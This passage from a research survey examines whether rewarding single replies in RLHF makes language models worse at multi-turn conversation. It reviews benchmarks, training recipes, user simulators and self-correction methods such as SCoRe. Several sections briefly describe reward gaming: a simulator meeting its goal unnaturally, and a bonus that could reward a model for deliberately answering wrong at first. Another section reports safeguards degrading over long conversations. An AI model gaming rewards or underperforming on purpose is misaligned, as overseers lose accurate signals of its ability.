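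Written feedback is slower still. For *MINT (2023)*, a benchmark for models that use tools and receive feedback in words, two people wrote feedback on 113 attempts at various tasks, taking an average of 96 seconds per turn. At that pace, and at the average US private-sector wage of $33.82 an hour, feedback on each of the 256,000 replies in InstructGPT's final stage would take more than 6,800 hours and cost about $230,000. A large company could pay that, but training would have to wait for people after every batch, whereas a reward model scores replies almost immediately.

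Another problem is that a developer can't return a user to an earlier point in a conversation. A program can easily do this with a model by giving it the partial conversation again, as Gao and colleagues note. To find out whether the assistant should have written the letter or asked a question, a developer would want the same user to respond to both, but a user who has read the letter can't respond to the question as if they hadn't. The developer could use two similar users, but the differences between them would add noise to the comparison. Bandit training avoids the problem because it needs only a list of prompts. Anthropic had a language model write 369,000 extra prompts for this purpose, and nobody had to respond to the policy's replies.

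A user simulator is a language model that plays the user. It can return to any point in a conversation and give another response, but it has to behave like a user. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural (2026)* describes training simulators to pursue a given goal while writing as people do. A simulator can meet one aim by failing at the other, for example by putting all its information into the first message, which serves the goal but is unnatural. An assistant trained with that simulator would have no need to ask questions, because the first message would already contain the answers.

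Finally, it is hard to tell which replies made a conversation good. The manager eventually got the right notice, but the first draft was too long and the second left out the hours. A single high score at the end would reward all three replies. Gao and colleagues assume that a learned reward model can accurately score a finished conversation but not each turn's contribution to it.

The reference letter example shows how much data it can take to tell which of two first replies to a single request is better. If the assistant writes a letter first, the conversation scores 1 when the guess is right, 0.9 after a successful correction and −0.1 after a failed one. If it asks first, the conversation scores 0.9 or, occasionally, −0.1. The two averages differ by 0.09, but scores vary so much between conversations that a developer would need about 115 conversations of each kind before this difference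 was twice its standard error. A rater can compare the first replies in seconds, though in this example most raters would choose the worse one.

### How recipes since Llama 3 treat conversations

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models (2024)*, Meta's account of its next generation of models, describes in detail how annotators labelled conversations in which the model used tools such as a search engine. One request in these conversations can lead to several assistant messages, so annotators compared two versions of each message with the same context. If both had major problems, they edited one. The chosen or edited message was added to the conversation, which then continued. Annotators could therefore give feedback on every step, but they judged each message before seeing what it led to. Meta began with single-turn tool use and moved to longer dialogues as the model improved.

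The Llama 3 team also noticed a gap between training and use. Once deployed, a model "may interact with humans or other models" and has to improve its reasoning in response to feedback. For mathematics and reasoning, the team prompted the model to correct its incorrect attempts and trained it on the results. The training data then includes corrections, but the model still learns by imitating the corrected answers.

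*HelpSteer3-Preference (2025)* is a public dataset in which three to five annotators compared replies to each prompt. Many prompts are conversations, but the annotators judged only the last assistant message. The developers wanted no ChatGPT text in the data, even as context, so they replaced the assistant's earlier messages with ones from 17 other models. A user's follow-up may therefore respond to a message that is no longer there. Someone who wrote "make it shorter" after a long ChatGPT reply could now seem to be complaining about a short one. This matters little when comparing final replies, but a model can't learn from such a conversation how users react to what it writes.

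*InterMT (2025)*, a dataset of conversations with both images and text, is an exception. Its annotators judged both individual turns and the whole conversation, and also wrote feedback. They were instructed to consider how each turn contributes to the conversation, which ordinary comparisons leave out.

Two projects from 2026 train models for spoken conversation, where whole exchanges might matter most. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) started from about 300 hours of recorded telephone calls between people. At each turn, their model generated ten candidate replies, and automatic judges picked better and worse ones for qualities such as coherence and clear audio. This produced 165,700 preference pairs, each comparing single replies given the conversation up to that point. The team then trained the model on these pairs with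 DPO.

The *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report (2026)*, from StepFun, says the reward model learned from judgments of "end-to-end interactions". In the reward formula, however, a judge compares one reply with a reference reply, given a fixed dialogue history. The SFT data included follow-up questions, interruptions and changes of mind. The model scored 41.15 on a benchmark of multi-turn spoken dialogue, compared with 24.61 for its predecessor. A model can therefore improve a lot at conversation while being rewarded one reply at a time, but both the SFT data and the reward changed, so the scores don't show which caused the improvement.

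By October 2026, some researchers were training on complete simulated conversations. *MIMESIS (2026)* first trains a user simulator, then holds it fixed while the assistant has a group of conversations with it for each task. It trains the assistant with GRPO, rewarding its replies according to how well the task went. It also turns the thoughts and reactions the simulator generates into coaching notes on individual replies, which adds some of the turn-by-turn guidance that a single result for the task lacks.

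*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback (2026)* combines a conversation-wide objective with ratings of individual replies. The assistant talks to a simulated user, and either a separate judge or the simulator rates each reply given the conversation so far. Training maximises the average rating over the whole conversation.

The table compares these recipes. HelpSteer3-Preference and InterMT are missing because they are datasets, which developers can use with different objectives.

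| Recipe | Data | What gets a label or score | What training maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mostly single requests, some chat | One reply | That reply's score |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Conversations and single requests | One message | That message's score |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Conversations | One reply at each turn | That reply's score |
| Llama 3, tool use | Conversations with tool calls | One message at each step | Preference for that message |
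| Arora and colleagues | Recorded telephone calls | One reply at each turn | Preference for that reply |
| Step-Audio-R1.5 | Conversations | One reply against a reference | That reply's score |
| *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* | Simulated conversations | Each reply, given the history | Average score over the conversation |
| *MIMESIS* | Simulated conversations | The result of the task | Reward for the whole task |

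Averaging scores over a conversation may not correct a short-sighted label. In the reference letter example, suppose a judge gives the right letter 1 and both a wrong letter and a question 0. If the assistant writes a letter first, it guesses correctly 60% of the time and averages 1. In the other 40% of cases, it scores 0 and then has an even chance of success, for an average of 0.25. The expected average is therefore 0.70. If the assistant asks first, it scores 0 and then has a 95% chance of success, for an expected average of only 0.475. Asking first would score higher only if the judge gave the question itself more than 0.45. Even an objective that covers the whole conversation therefore depends on whether the judge recognises a useful question.

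Training on long tasks with tools also extends the horizon. In Lang and colleagues' formulation, a call to a program is an action, and the program's output is part of the next state. A coding agent may take hundreds of such steps and get its reward at the end. This can teach it to plan and recover from failed tests. But if no user speaks between the request and the result, the agent gets no practice at asking what someone wants or responding to a complaint.

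Lambert's summary still describes RLHF's horizon as "often single-step", though it notes that multi-turn problems can be modelled with a longer horizon. He also says that developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the reward for current versions of ChatGPT and Claude depends on a single reply and how much on how the conversation develops.

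## Does training on single replies make models worse in conversation?

Models do worse when users spread a request over several messages than when they give it all at once. It is much harder to show that rewarding single replies causes this drop, because most studies compare models that also differ in other ways, and several other causes could produce the same result.

### How large the drop is

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured the drop with a method called sharding. The researchers split complete requests from existing tests into smaller pieces, or shards, that together carry the same information, and checked every split by hand. One request is a maths problem about Josh, who buys a house, repairs it and wants to know his profit. In the split version, the user first says only that Josh sold his home and asks how much he made. The purchase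 price, the repair costs and the rise in value come in later messages.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces of the request and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fits the conversation, so an assistant that asks about repairs will be told about repairs next. The software scores each answer the assistant attempts. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out, and the best attempt counts. This scoring favours the split version, because an assistant that gets the whole request at once has only one attempt.

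The study covered 15 models and six tasks, with about 100 requests per task and ten runs of each. When a request was split across several messages, models scored on average 39% lower than when they got it all in one. To check whether splitting the requests had lost information, the researchers also put all the pieces into a single message as a list. Models then kept 95% of their score on the original request. GPT-4.1's results show the pattern. Scores are out of 100, but the tasks use different measures.

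| Task | Whole request | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

An average can fall because a model's best work gets worse or because its results vary more. Laban and colleagues separated these by comparing the ten runs of each request. If $S_{90}$ and $S_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores, they define aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ as

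$$A = S_{90}, \qquad U = S_{90} - S_{10}$$

Aptitude fell by about 15%, while unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 82 to 71 on good runs and from 68 to 24 on bad runs. The model could usually still do the task, but its success depended much more on how each conversation happened to go.

In the bad runs, models tended to attempt a full answer too early, guess the missing details, and then build on that attempt even after the user had supplied the real ones. Telling the model that the request might arrive in pieces raised scores by only about 1%. Good and bad runs still differed by about 30 points when the randomness was removed from the model's choice of words. Having the user repeat every earlier piece at each turn helped more, by 15–20%, but scores stayed below those for requests given in a single message.

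The researchers also varied the number of pieces for 31 of the more complex requests, because splitting a request into many small pieces may seem artificial. GPT-4o's 10th-percentile score was 81 with the whole request in one message, 38 with two messages and 19 with eight, so most of the drop came from splitting the request in two.

Newer models have improved somewhat. Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The models improved most in Python, where some lost only 10–20%.

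Li, Li and colleagues ran the same requests on five models (*What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, September 2026). On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and the small open model Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. These losses are in points, and the study scored only the final reply, so they aren't directly comparable with the 39% and 33%. Grok 4.5 scored highest on whole requests but lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna, so a higher score on whole requests doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

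### Comparing models before and after training

A developer could test whether single-reply rewards cause the drop by training the same model twice on the same conversations and having people talk to both versions. In one version, the reward for each reply would depend on that reply alone, and in the other it would also depend on what follows. The most direct evidence is Gao and colleagues' comparison of training schemes, which resembles this test but used simulated users.

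Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used their benchmark MINT to compare pretrained models with assistants trained from them. MINT has 586 problems in reasoning, coding and a text-based household simulator, where a model has to carry out chores step by step. The model gets up to five turns per problem. In each turn, it can run Python code and see the result, or propose a solution, with at most two proposals per problem. In the basic version, after making the request, the user only tells the model if its first proposal is wrong, so most of the interaction is with software.

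The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after the extra training.

| Model | Training | Reasoning | Household tasks | Code | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | RLHF | 18.7 → 20.2 | 59.0 → 21.6 | 12.5 → 8.8 | 26.4 → 17.9 |
| CodeLlama-34B | SFT | 17.4 → 14.9 | 63.4 → 37.3 | 18.4 → 2.2 | 28.2 → 17.1 |
| Lemur-70B | SFT | 16.1 → 31.6 | 61.2 → 59.7 | 15.4 → 27.2 | 26.3 → 37.0 |

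The fall for Llama-2-70B comes almost entirely from the household simulator. The RLHF model solved about 50 fewer of the 134 household tasks, about five fewer coding problems and about five more reasoning problems. Meta had also fine-tuned this model on demonstrations before RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show which stage caused the fall. Wang and colleagues say it is hard to conclude that RLHF in general hurts performance.

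Formatting problems confound some of the other results. MINT requires a model to mark its code with a particular tag so that the software can find and run it. The fine-tuned version of CodeLlama-34B used a different label on every coding problem, probably one learned from its training data. Its 2.2% success rate on code is therefore a poor measure of its ability to work over several turns. The Vicuna models, which were trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, put a stray backslash before underscores, which breaks Python code. Wang and colleagues found the same error in at least 15% of the shared conversations.

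Format errors don't explain everything, though. The fine-tuned version of CodeLlama-34B almost never broke the format in the household tasks, yet its success rate fell from 63.4% to 37.3%. The researchers don't list Llama-2-70B among the models with format problems either.

Lemur shows that further training can also help a lot. Wang and colleagues suspect that Lemur improved partly because it was trained on the shared ChatGPT conversations, which have several turns. If so, it got better at multi-turn tasks partly by imitating ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained by ranking one message at a time.

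A second version of the test, in which GPT-4 wrote feedback on each step, is more relevant to how well models take correction. The feedback raised the pretrained Llama-2-70B's success rate by 8.9 points and the RLHF model's by 8.7, so RLHF barely changed how much the largest model gained from feedback. The smallest Llama 2 gained less after RLHF, 1.7 points compared with 4.9 before. GPT-4's feedback seems to have been realistic enough for this purpose, since GPT-3.5 did about as well with it as with feedback written by people.

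### Changing how the replies are labelled

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with clarifying questions isolates the effect of training better, because it compares two versions of training that used the same model, algorithm and candidate replies. After SFT, each model generated six clarifying questions for every search query, and DPO trained it to prefer some over others. One version used rankings from Starling, a public reward model fitted to 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. The other ranked each question by the final answers it led to after a simulated user replied.

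The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for the final answers.

| Model | After SFT | With single-turn labels | With labels that look one exchange ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma, 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Looking ahead gave the best scores for all three models, but compared with SFT alone, the single-turn labels still improved Llama 2 and made little difference to the other two. On this evidence, single-turn labels miss useful information about conversations but don't make models worse at them.

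Even this comparison changed more than the length of the lookahead. The new labels were based on checking where each question led against the correct answers, whereas Starling scored the questions without them. On queries with only one meaning, which needed no clarification, Llama 2 still scored higher with the new labels (38.3) than with single-turn labels (31.0). The simulated user also had the right answer, so its replies could contain hints, although the researchers excluded replies that gave the answer away. A fairer comparison would also give the single-turn judge the correct answers.

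All the models in the table always asked a question, so the comparison shows which questions they learned to ask but not whether they learned when to ask. Single-turn labels should do the most harm when a model has to decide whether to ask, as in the example of the reference for Maya.

### Adding conversations to the training data

The simplest explanation for the drop is that the training data contains too few conversations. If so, developers could fix it by adding more, without changing how they reward replies.

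In an early experiment, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen single exchanges, with no reinforcement learning. The model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After they added 30 dialogues to the training data, a new version failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. The test was tiny, but it suggests that a pretrained model already has much of the ability to hold a conversation and needs only a few examples to show it.

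Later work with a complete training recipe found smaller gains. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's reply at the end of a conversation with its reply to the final message alone. The earlier messages were on related topics, but the final message always contained everything needed to answer it. GPT-4.1 judged which reply was better. If the earlier conversation made no difference, each reply would win half the time. GPT-5 Chat's in-conversation replies won 40.2% of the time and GPT-5.2's won 47.6%. Only Qwen 3 8B did better in conversation, at 53.2%.

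Graf and colleagues made training conversations by adding invented earlier turns before single requests from the Olmo 3 data. Some of these turns were rewordings of the request, as if from a dissatisfied user, and others were related questions. The researchers also made conversations by having models talk to each other. They then added 10,000 or 20,000 of these conversations to the training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions and MMLU tests knowledge, both with single requests.

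| Training | Win rate against own single-turn replies | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SFT | 30.1% | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| SFT with 10,000 conversations added | 42.9% | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| DPO without conversations | 35.0% | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| DPO with 10,000 conversations added | 41.2% | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| DPO with 20,000 conversations added, some from models talking to each other | 44.2% | 82.8 | 68.0 |

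With DPO, the added conversations raised the win rate from 15 points below parity to about 6 below, with almost no loss on single requests. The preference pairs still compared only final replies, so training on more varied conversation histories can close much of this gap even with a single-reply objective. SFT on such data improved conversation even more but lowered scores on both of the other tests by about five points. Graf and colleagues suspect that SFT depends more on the quality of the models that wrote the examples.

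The test used GPT-4's replies as the earlier assistant messages for every model, so it measures only how well a model continues from those replies. It can't show whether a model's own early replies help or mislead the user, which is where a multi-turn reward should make the most difference.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models directly on split requests. They started from the fact that a model often answers correctly when it gets all the pieces in one message, which means that it already has the ability to do the task. Their training has two stages:

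1. SFT teaches the model to wait or ask for a missing detail until it has everything, then answer. The final answers in the examples are ones the model itself got right when it saw all the pieces at once.
2. The model goes through a split conversation, writing its own intermediate replies. At the end, training moves its token probabilities for the final answer towards those the original model gives when it sees all the pieces in one message.

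They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems, using Laban and colleagues' method. To measure how much of the gap the training closed, they divided the improvement by the original gap:

$$R = \frac{\text{split score after training} - \text{split score before}}{\text{one-message score before} - \text{split score before}}$$

Qwen2.5-7B's score on split problems rose from 58.9 to 78.7. Its original score with all the pieces in one message was 85.0, so $R = 19.8/26.1$, or 76%. Across the five models, $R$ ranged from 75% to 100%. Scores on ordinary single requests stayed about the same, except for the smallest model, which lost 7.6 points when all the pieces came in one message.

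For Llama-3.1-8B, SFT alone raised the score from 44.7 to 55.6. Adding the second stage raised it to 60.0 with prewritten intermediate replies and to 71.7 when the model wrote its own. This is strong evidence that unfamiliar histories are part of the problem, as Gao and colleagues' comparison of recorded and fresh histories also suggested. The method closes most of the gap without a multi-turn reward, since the second stage trains only the final answer and gives the earlier replies no credit for making it possible.

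However, the training closely matches the test. In a split conversation, a model that waits will eventually get every piece, so it loses nothing by waiting. Real users may expect a rough draft after the first message, or stop before they have given every detail. Chen and colleagues did test one less cooperative user, who gave false values and later corrected them, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy stayed about the same. The result also shows only that training can remove most of the gap, which doesn't establish that training on single replies caused it.

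### Requests that leave things out

Other explanations start with the conversation itself. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the model can still do the task but misunderstands what the user wants. In their account, the chance of a good reply depends on two steps. Simplified, and assuming that a model which misreads the request always fails, it is

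$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{understands the request}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{understands})$$

If GPT-4.1 can write 93% of the database queries when it interprets the requests correctly, its score of 46% on split requests would mean that it interprets about half of them correctly. Liu and colleagues say that larger models and better training can't solve this alone, because users leave out information that no model could recover.

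That is true after the first message of a split conversation, but by the end the user has supplied every piece. Models do nearly as well when they get the same pieces in one list as when they get the original request, so missing information can't explain why they still fail at the end of the conversation. Liu and colleagues' proposed remedy also depends on the user having supplied the information. A second model, guided by general lessons from earlier failures, rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction before the assistant answers. Chen and colleagues' results are also evidence against the claim that training can't help, at least for small models.

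Liu and colleagues also point out that strong and weak models lose nearly the same share of their score, which they take as a sign that all of them make the same assumptions about an average user. They put the loss at about 60%, but in Laban and colleagues' results, models kept roughly 60% of their score. Models do lose similar shares, but a habit learned in training could explain this equally well.

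Liu and colleagues include training in their own explanation. They call early guessing a rational strategy for a model rewarded for being helpful and penalised for evasive replies. They don't test this, but it fits the reasoning about single-turn labels. On this account, the model guesses because raters like complete answers, then treats the user's next message as acceptance of the guess.

In *TurnWise*, recent models usually do only slightly worse in conversation than on single requests when the last message is complete. In a version of the test that compares each model with a fixed reference model, GPT-5.2 won 82.1% of the time in conversation and 83.5% on single requests. Compared with Laban and colleagues' study, this suggests that combining details from several messages is harder for models than answering a complete request after earlier messages, though the comparison is rough because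 the tasks and scoring differ.

### Long histories and earlier mistakes

Models can also lose track of information in very long texts. This is unlikely to explain the results on split requests, because most of the conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens, and the drop appeared even with only two messages. The contents of the earlier conversation may matter more than its length.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task so simple that almost any failure must come from carrying it out repeatedly. The prompt lists words, each with a number. At every turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

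Even a constant error rate will eventually spoil a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of completing $H$ steps without an error falls to one half when

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

With $p = 0.99$ at every step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. Most of the models tested got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Its accuracy fell as it went on.

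To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Even when all of them were right, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level because of the length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this further drop self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation, since a text with many errors is likely to contain more. If so, the cause lies at least partly in pretraining. Larger models were just as affected, but models that reason at length before answering were not.

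Reasoning models did do worse in Laban and colleagues' conversations, however. OpenAI's o3 lost 36% of its score and DeepSeek-R1 lost 39%, about the same as the other models. One possible reason for the difference is that in the adding task, a model can avoid its old errors by recalculating the total from the user's words. In a split request, an early guess about what the user wants doesn't look like an error, and the model can easily confuse it with the user's actual requirements. The two reasoning models wrote replies about a third longer than the others, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

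Li and colleagues tested how much a model's own earlier replies contribute to the drop. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant message except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model generate its final reply again. If earlier guesses caused most of the drop, removing them should have reversed most of it. Across nearly 3,000 conversations, scores rose by an average of only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average drop for the five models.

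That small average combines large gains and losses. Scores for calling software tools rose by 22.3 points, while scores for Python fell by 13.3, probably because the earlier replies contained useful code. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change made 51% of the failed conversations succeed and 15% of the successful ones fail. Filling the gaps with a neutral word, repeated to match the length of the original replies, gave almost the same result as the short version, so the benefit doesn't come from shortening the history.

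Some failures would have become successes on a second try anyway. To account for this, the researchers took 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations in which splitting the request had hurt its score, and reran them with and without the original replies. The average score was 36 points higher without the replies than with them. A model's own replies can therefore do a lot of harm in conversations that have gone wrong, though they are often useful in others.

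The researchers also tried replacing one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements changed nothing. The harmful reply could come early or late, which makes it hard to give a model a simple rule for what to ignore.

None of these edits change the user's messages. If the assistant had asked about repair costs, the user's answer would remain even after an edit removed the question. The experiment therefore can't measure how a better early reply would have changed the user's next message, which is the effect that single-turn training ignores.

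### How realistic are the simulated users?

A simulated user could make the drop look larger or smaller than it is. Liu and colleagues describe the users in the split conversations as passive, because they move on to the next detail even when the assistant has made a wrong assumption. But the apartment manager complained as soon as the notice was too long, and objections like that might help a model recover.

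Laban and colleagues think their figures probably underestimate how often models get lost. Their simulated users have a clear goal from the start, never change their minds, and always supply every detail in the end, whereas real users misunderstand things, contradict themselves and give up. But the researchers had no human conversations to compare with the simulated ones. They also tested only English text and tasks that are fairly easy to score, so the drop in performance could be different in creative writing or personal advice.

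*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5's answers scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question, 64.3 on the first follow-up and 59.0 on the second. GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2 over the same questions. The decline is consistent with results from studies with simulated users, but follow-up questions may be harder, especially if patients ask again about whatever the first answer didn't settle. To separate the effect of the conversation from the difficulty of the questions, someone would have to rewrite each follow-up as a complete question and ask it in a new conversation.

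### Safeguards in long conversations

A model's safety behaviour can also get worse as a conversation goes on. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in its post *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training might degrade in long ones. For example, it said, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, but after many messages it might give an answer that went against its safeguards.

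OpenAI did not say that judging one reply at a time was the cause. One possible cause is too little training on later turns, which may also explain how Anthropic's 2022 models responded to harmful requests after the first turn. A long conversation also contains more of the model's own replies, which influence what it writes next. One unsafe reply could therefore make another more likely, as wrong sums did in the adding task.

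In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in its tests of longer sensitive conversations. The company had worked with mental health experts and changed the model's training, among other things, so the result suggests that developers can reduce the problem. It doesn't show which change helped, or whether the training began to reward replies based on what happened later in the conversation.

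## Can a model be trained to take correction over several rounds?

Users have to correct a model less often if its first replies are better or if each correction works better. Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a model, one mainly to give better first replies and the other mainly to respond better to corrections, and had the same people use both without knowing which was which.

### Teaching robots by chat

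Thirty-five non-engineers taught simulated robots by typing into a chat window. The 78 tasks covered five robots, including a robot dog and an arm with a three-fingered hand. After each message, Google's PaLM 2 model wrote 10 to 15 lines of code. The code set a goal, such as reducing the distance between a gripper and an apple, and other software computed the movements. The user watched the result and typed what should change, for up to seven rounds, then marked the session a success or a failure.

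Liang and colleagues define teachability as the average number of messages a person has to send before the robot succeeds, so lower is better. To improve teachability, they fine-tuned PaLM 2 on 299 successful sessions from 51 of the tasks, plus reworded copies of the users' messages. They kept the other 27 tasks for testing.

The version called Skip learned to go straight from the conversation so far to the code that eventually worked. The version called Rollouts learned to predict the whole rest of the session, including the user's messages. It chooses each reply by looking ahead:

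1. The model writes eight possible continuations of the session, playing both the user and itself.
2. The software keeps those that reach an end within 4,096 tokens. It treats each of them as a success, because the model trained only on successful sessions.
3. It picks the continuation with the fewest turns and sends only the first piece of code to the robot. If no continuation ended, it picks one at random.
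4. After the real user responds, the process starts again.

The researchers named their method Language Model Predictive Control after model predictive control, the engineering term for this kind of planning. It uses no reinforcement learning, but it chooses replies that are predicted to lead to a short conversation. In the earlier notation, the model itself estimates $T$, the probability of each message the user might send next.

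The table gives results on the 27 unseen tasks. The retrieval version is the original model with similar past sessions added to its prompt. The last column gives the share of sessions unsolved after the first turn that later succeeded. For Rollouts, 65.2% of all sessions were unsolved after the first turn and 31.5% of all sessions succeeded later, so the share is 31.5/65.2, or 48%.

| Model | Solved on first turn | Solved in the end | Turns per success | Unsolved after one turn, solved later |
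|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PaLM 2 | 17.5% | 39.4% | 2.4 | 27% |
| Retrieval | 27.9% | 51.9% | 2.0 | 33% |
| Skip | 41.7% | 59.4% | 1.6 | 31% |
| Rollouts | 34.8% | 66.3% | 1.9 | 48% |

Skip more than doubled the original model's success on the first turn but recovered from failed first turns only slightly more often than the original did. Rollouts improved less than Skip on the first turn and much more on later turns. This suggests that getting the first reply right and using correction are partly separate skills, and that training on complete sessions helps a model use correction.

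The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Skip solved more of the easy sessions immediately, so its remaining sessions were probably harder. Rollouts also chose among eight continuations while Skip wrote a single reply, which may explain some of Rollouts' advantage. The samples were also small, with about 350 sessions per model across all the tasks and perhaps 120 on unseen ones. The seven-point difference in overall success is therefore only about one standard error, while the difference in the last column is a little over two. On the tasks used in training, Skip did better overall, at 56.0% against 51.9%.

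Liang and colleagues suggest using Skip for the first reply and Rollouts after that. If Rollouts could solve 48% of the sessions Skip left unsolved, the combination would succeed in about 70% of all sessions. The actual rate would probably be lower, because the sessions Skip leaves unsolved are harder.

Some users were much better teachers than others, so the researchers scored each user by success rate, giving more weight to difficult tasks, and labeled sessions taught by the best quarter "top-user". Afterwards they gave the model that label in every session, whoever the user was, so it continued the conversation as if with a skilled teacher. In tests on two of the robots, leaving out the label lowered success on unseen tasks by 10.5 points for Rollouts and 26.1 for Skip. Training only on the top users' sessions lowered it by 21.7 and 13.6 points. Those users had supplied about a tenth of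 the data and covered few tasks, so the model still needed everyone else's sessions.

When Rollouts was trained on only three of the robots, its success rate on the other two, which had different commands, was also 31.5 points higher than the original model's. On eight tasks with real robots, the original model succeeded 53.8% of the time and Rollouts 75%, but successful sessions averaged 2.9 turns with either model. Adding failed sessions to the training data lowered success on unseen tasks by 14.0 points, and a second round of data collection and training brought no improvement.

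The users decided what counted as success. That works for measuring how well a robot does what its user wants, but it would be riskier for a question about a drug dose. The study also used no preference rankings and did not compare its method with RLHF, so it shows that training on whole sessions can help, but not that RLHF prevents a model from learning the same thing.

### Why examples of corrections aren't enough

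The robots' users said what was wrong, but *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) studies a harder problem, in which the model has to find its own mistakes. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered each of 500 maths problems, received a message saying there might be an error, and answered again. The message was the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. Accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first answers to 41.4% on the second.

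If a model is right with probability $A_1$ at first, spoils a share $s$ of its right answers and fixes a share $f$ of its wrong ones, its accuracy on the second attempt is

$$A_2 = A_1(1 - s) + (1 - A_1) f$$

On its second attempt, Gemini changed about 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed about 10% of its wrong ones. Since it had started with slightly more right answers than wrong ones, its accuracy fell.

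The obvious remedy is SFT on examples of successful corrections. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini on cases in which it had corrected a wrong answer, but accuracy still fell from 55.4% on the first attempt to 41.2% on the second. All the examples began with a mistake, so the model never practised leaving a right answer alone. When the researchers added examples of right answers left unchanged, it mostly stopped changing its answers. They also tried pairing wrong answers with separately written right ones. Accuracy then rose by 1.8 points between attempts, but the gain disappeared when they added examples of unchanged right answers to this training set too.

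One cause was covariate shift. During SFT, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own. The other cause was that it learned to repeat its first answer. Reinforcement learning fixes the covariate shift because the model practises on its own mistakes, but ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning didn't stop the repetition. The first and second attempts both improved, but the gap between them stayed about the same, since a model can get full reward by giving its best answer and then repeating it.

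The researchers' method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and uses a strong KL penalty to hold the first answer close to the original model's, so the model can score better only by revising. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second one:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha = 2$, the second answer earns 3 if it fixes a mistake, 1 if it keeps a right answer, and −2 if it spoils one. On paper, this gives a strange incentive, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total of 3, while two right answers earn only 2. A model could therefore gain by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. There was no sign of this in the results, as first answers became more accurate.

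| Training | First answer | Second answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| SFT on pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |

With SCoRe, the change in accuracy between attempts went from −11.2 points to +4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Most of this, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and the other 1.2 came from fixing more wrong answers. In a programming test with another Gemini model, most of the improvement came from fixing more mistakes, with the share of problems the model fixed rising from 7.9% to 15.2%.

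The model trained on single answers gave the best first answers, but its accuracy still fell on the second attempt. It fell much less than the original model's did, so this training didn't damage self-correction, but it also didn't teach the model to use a second attempt well. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, on problems whose answers a program could check.

### When good feedback doesn't work

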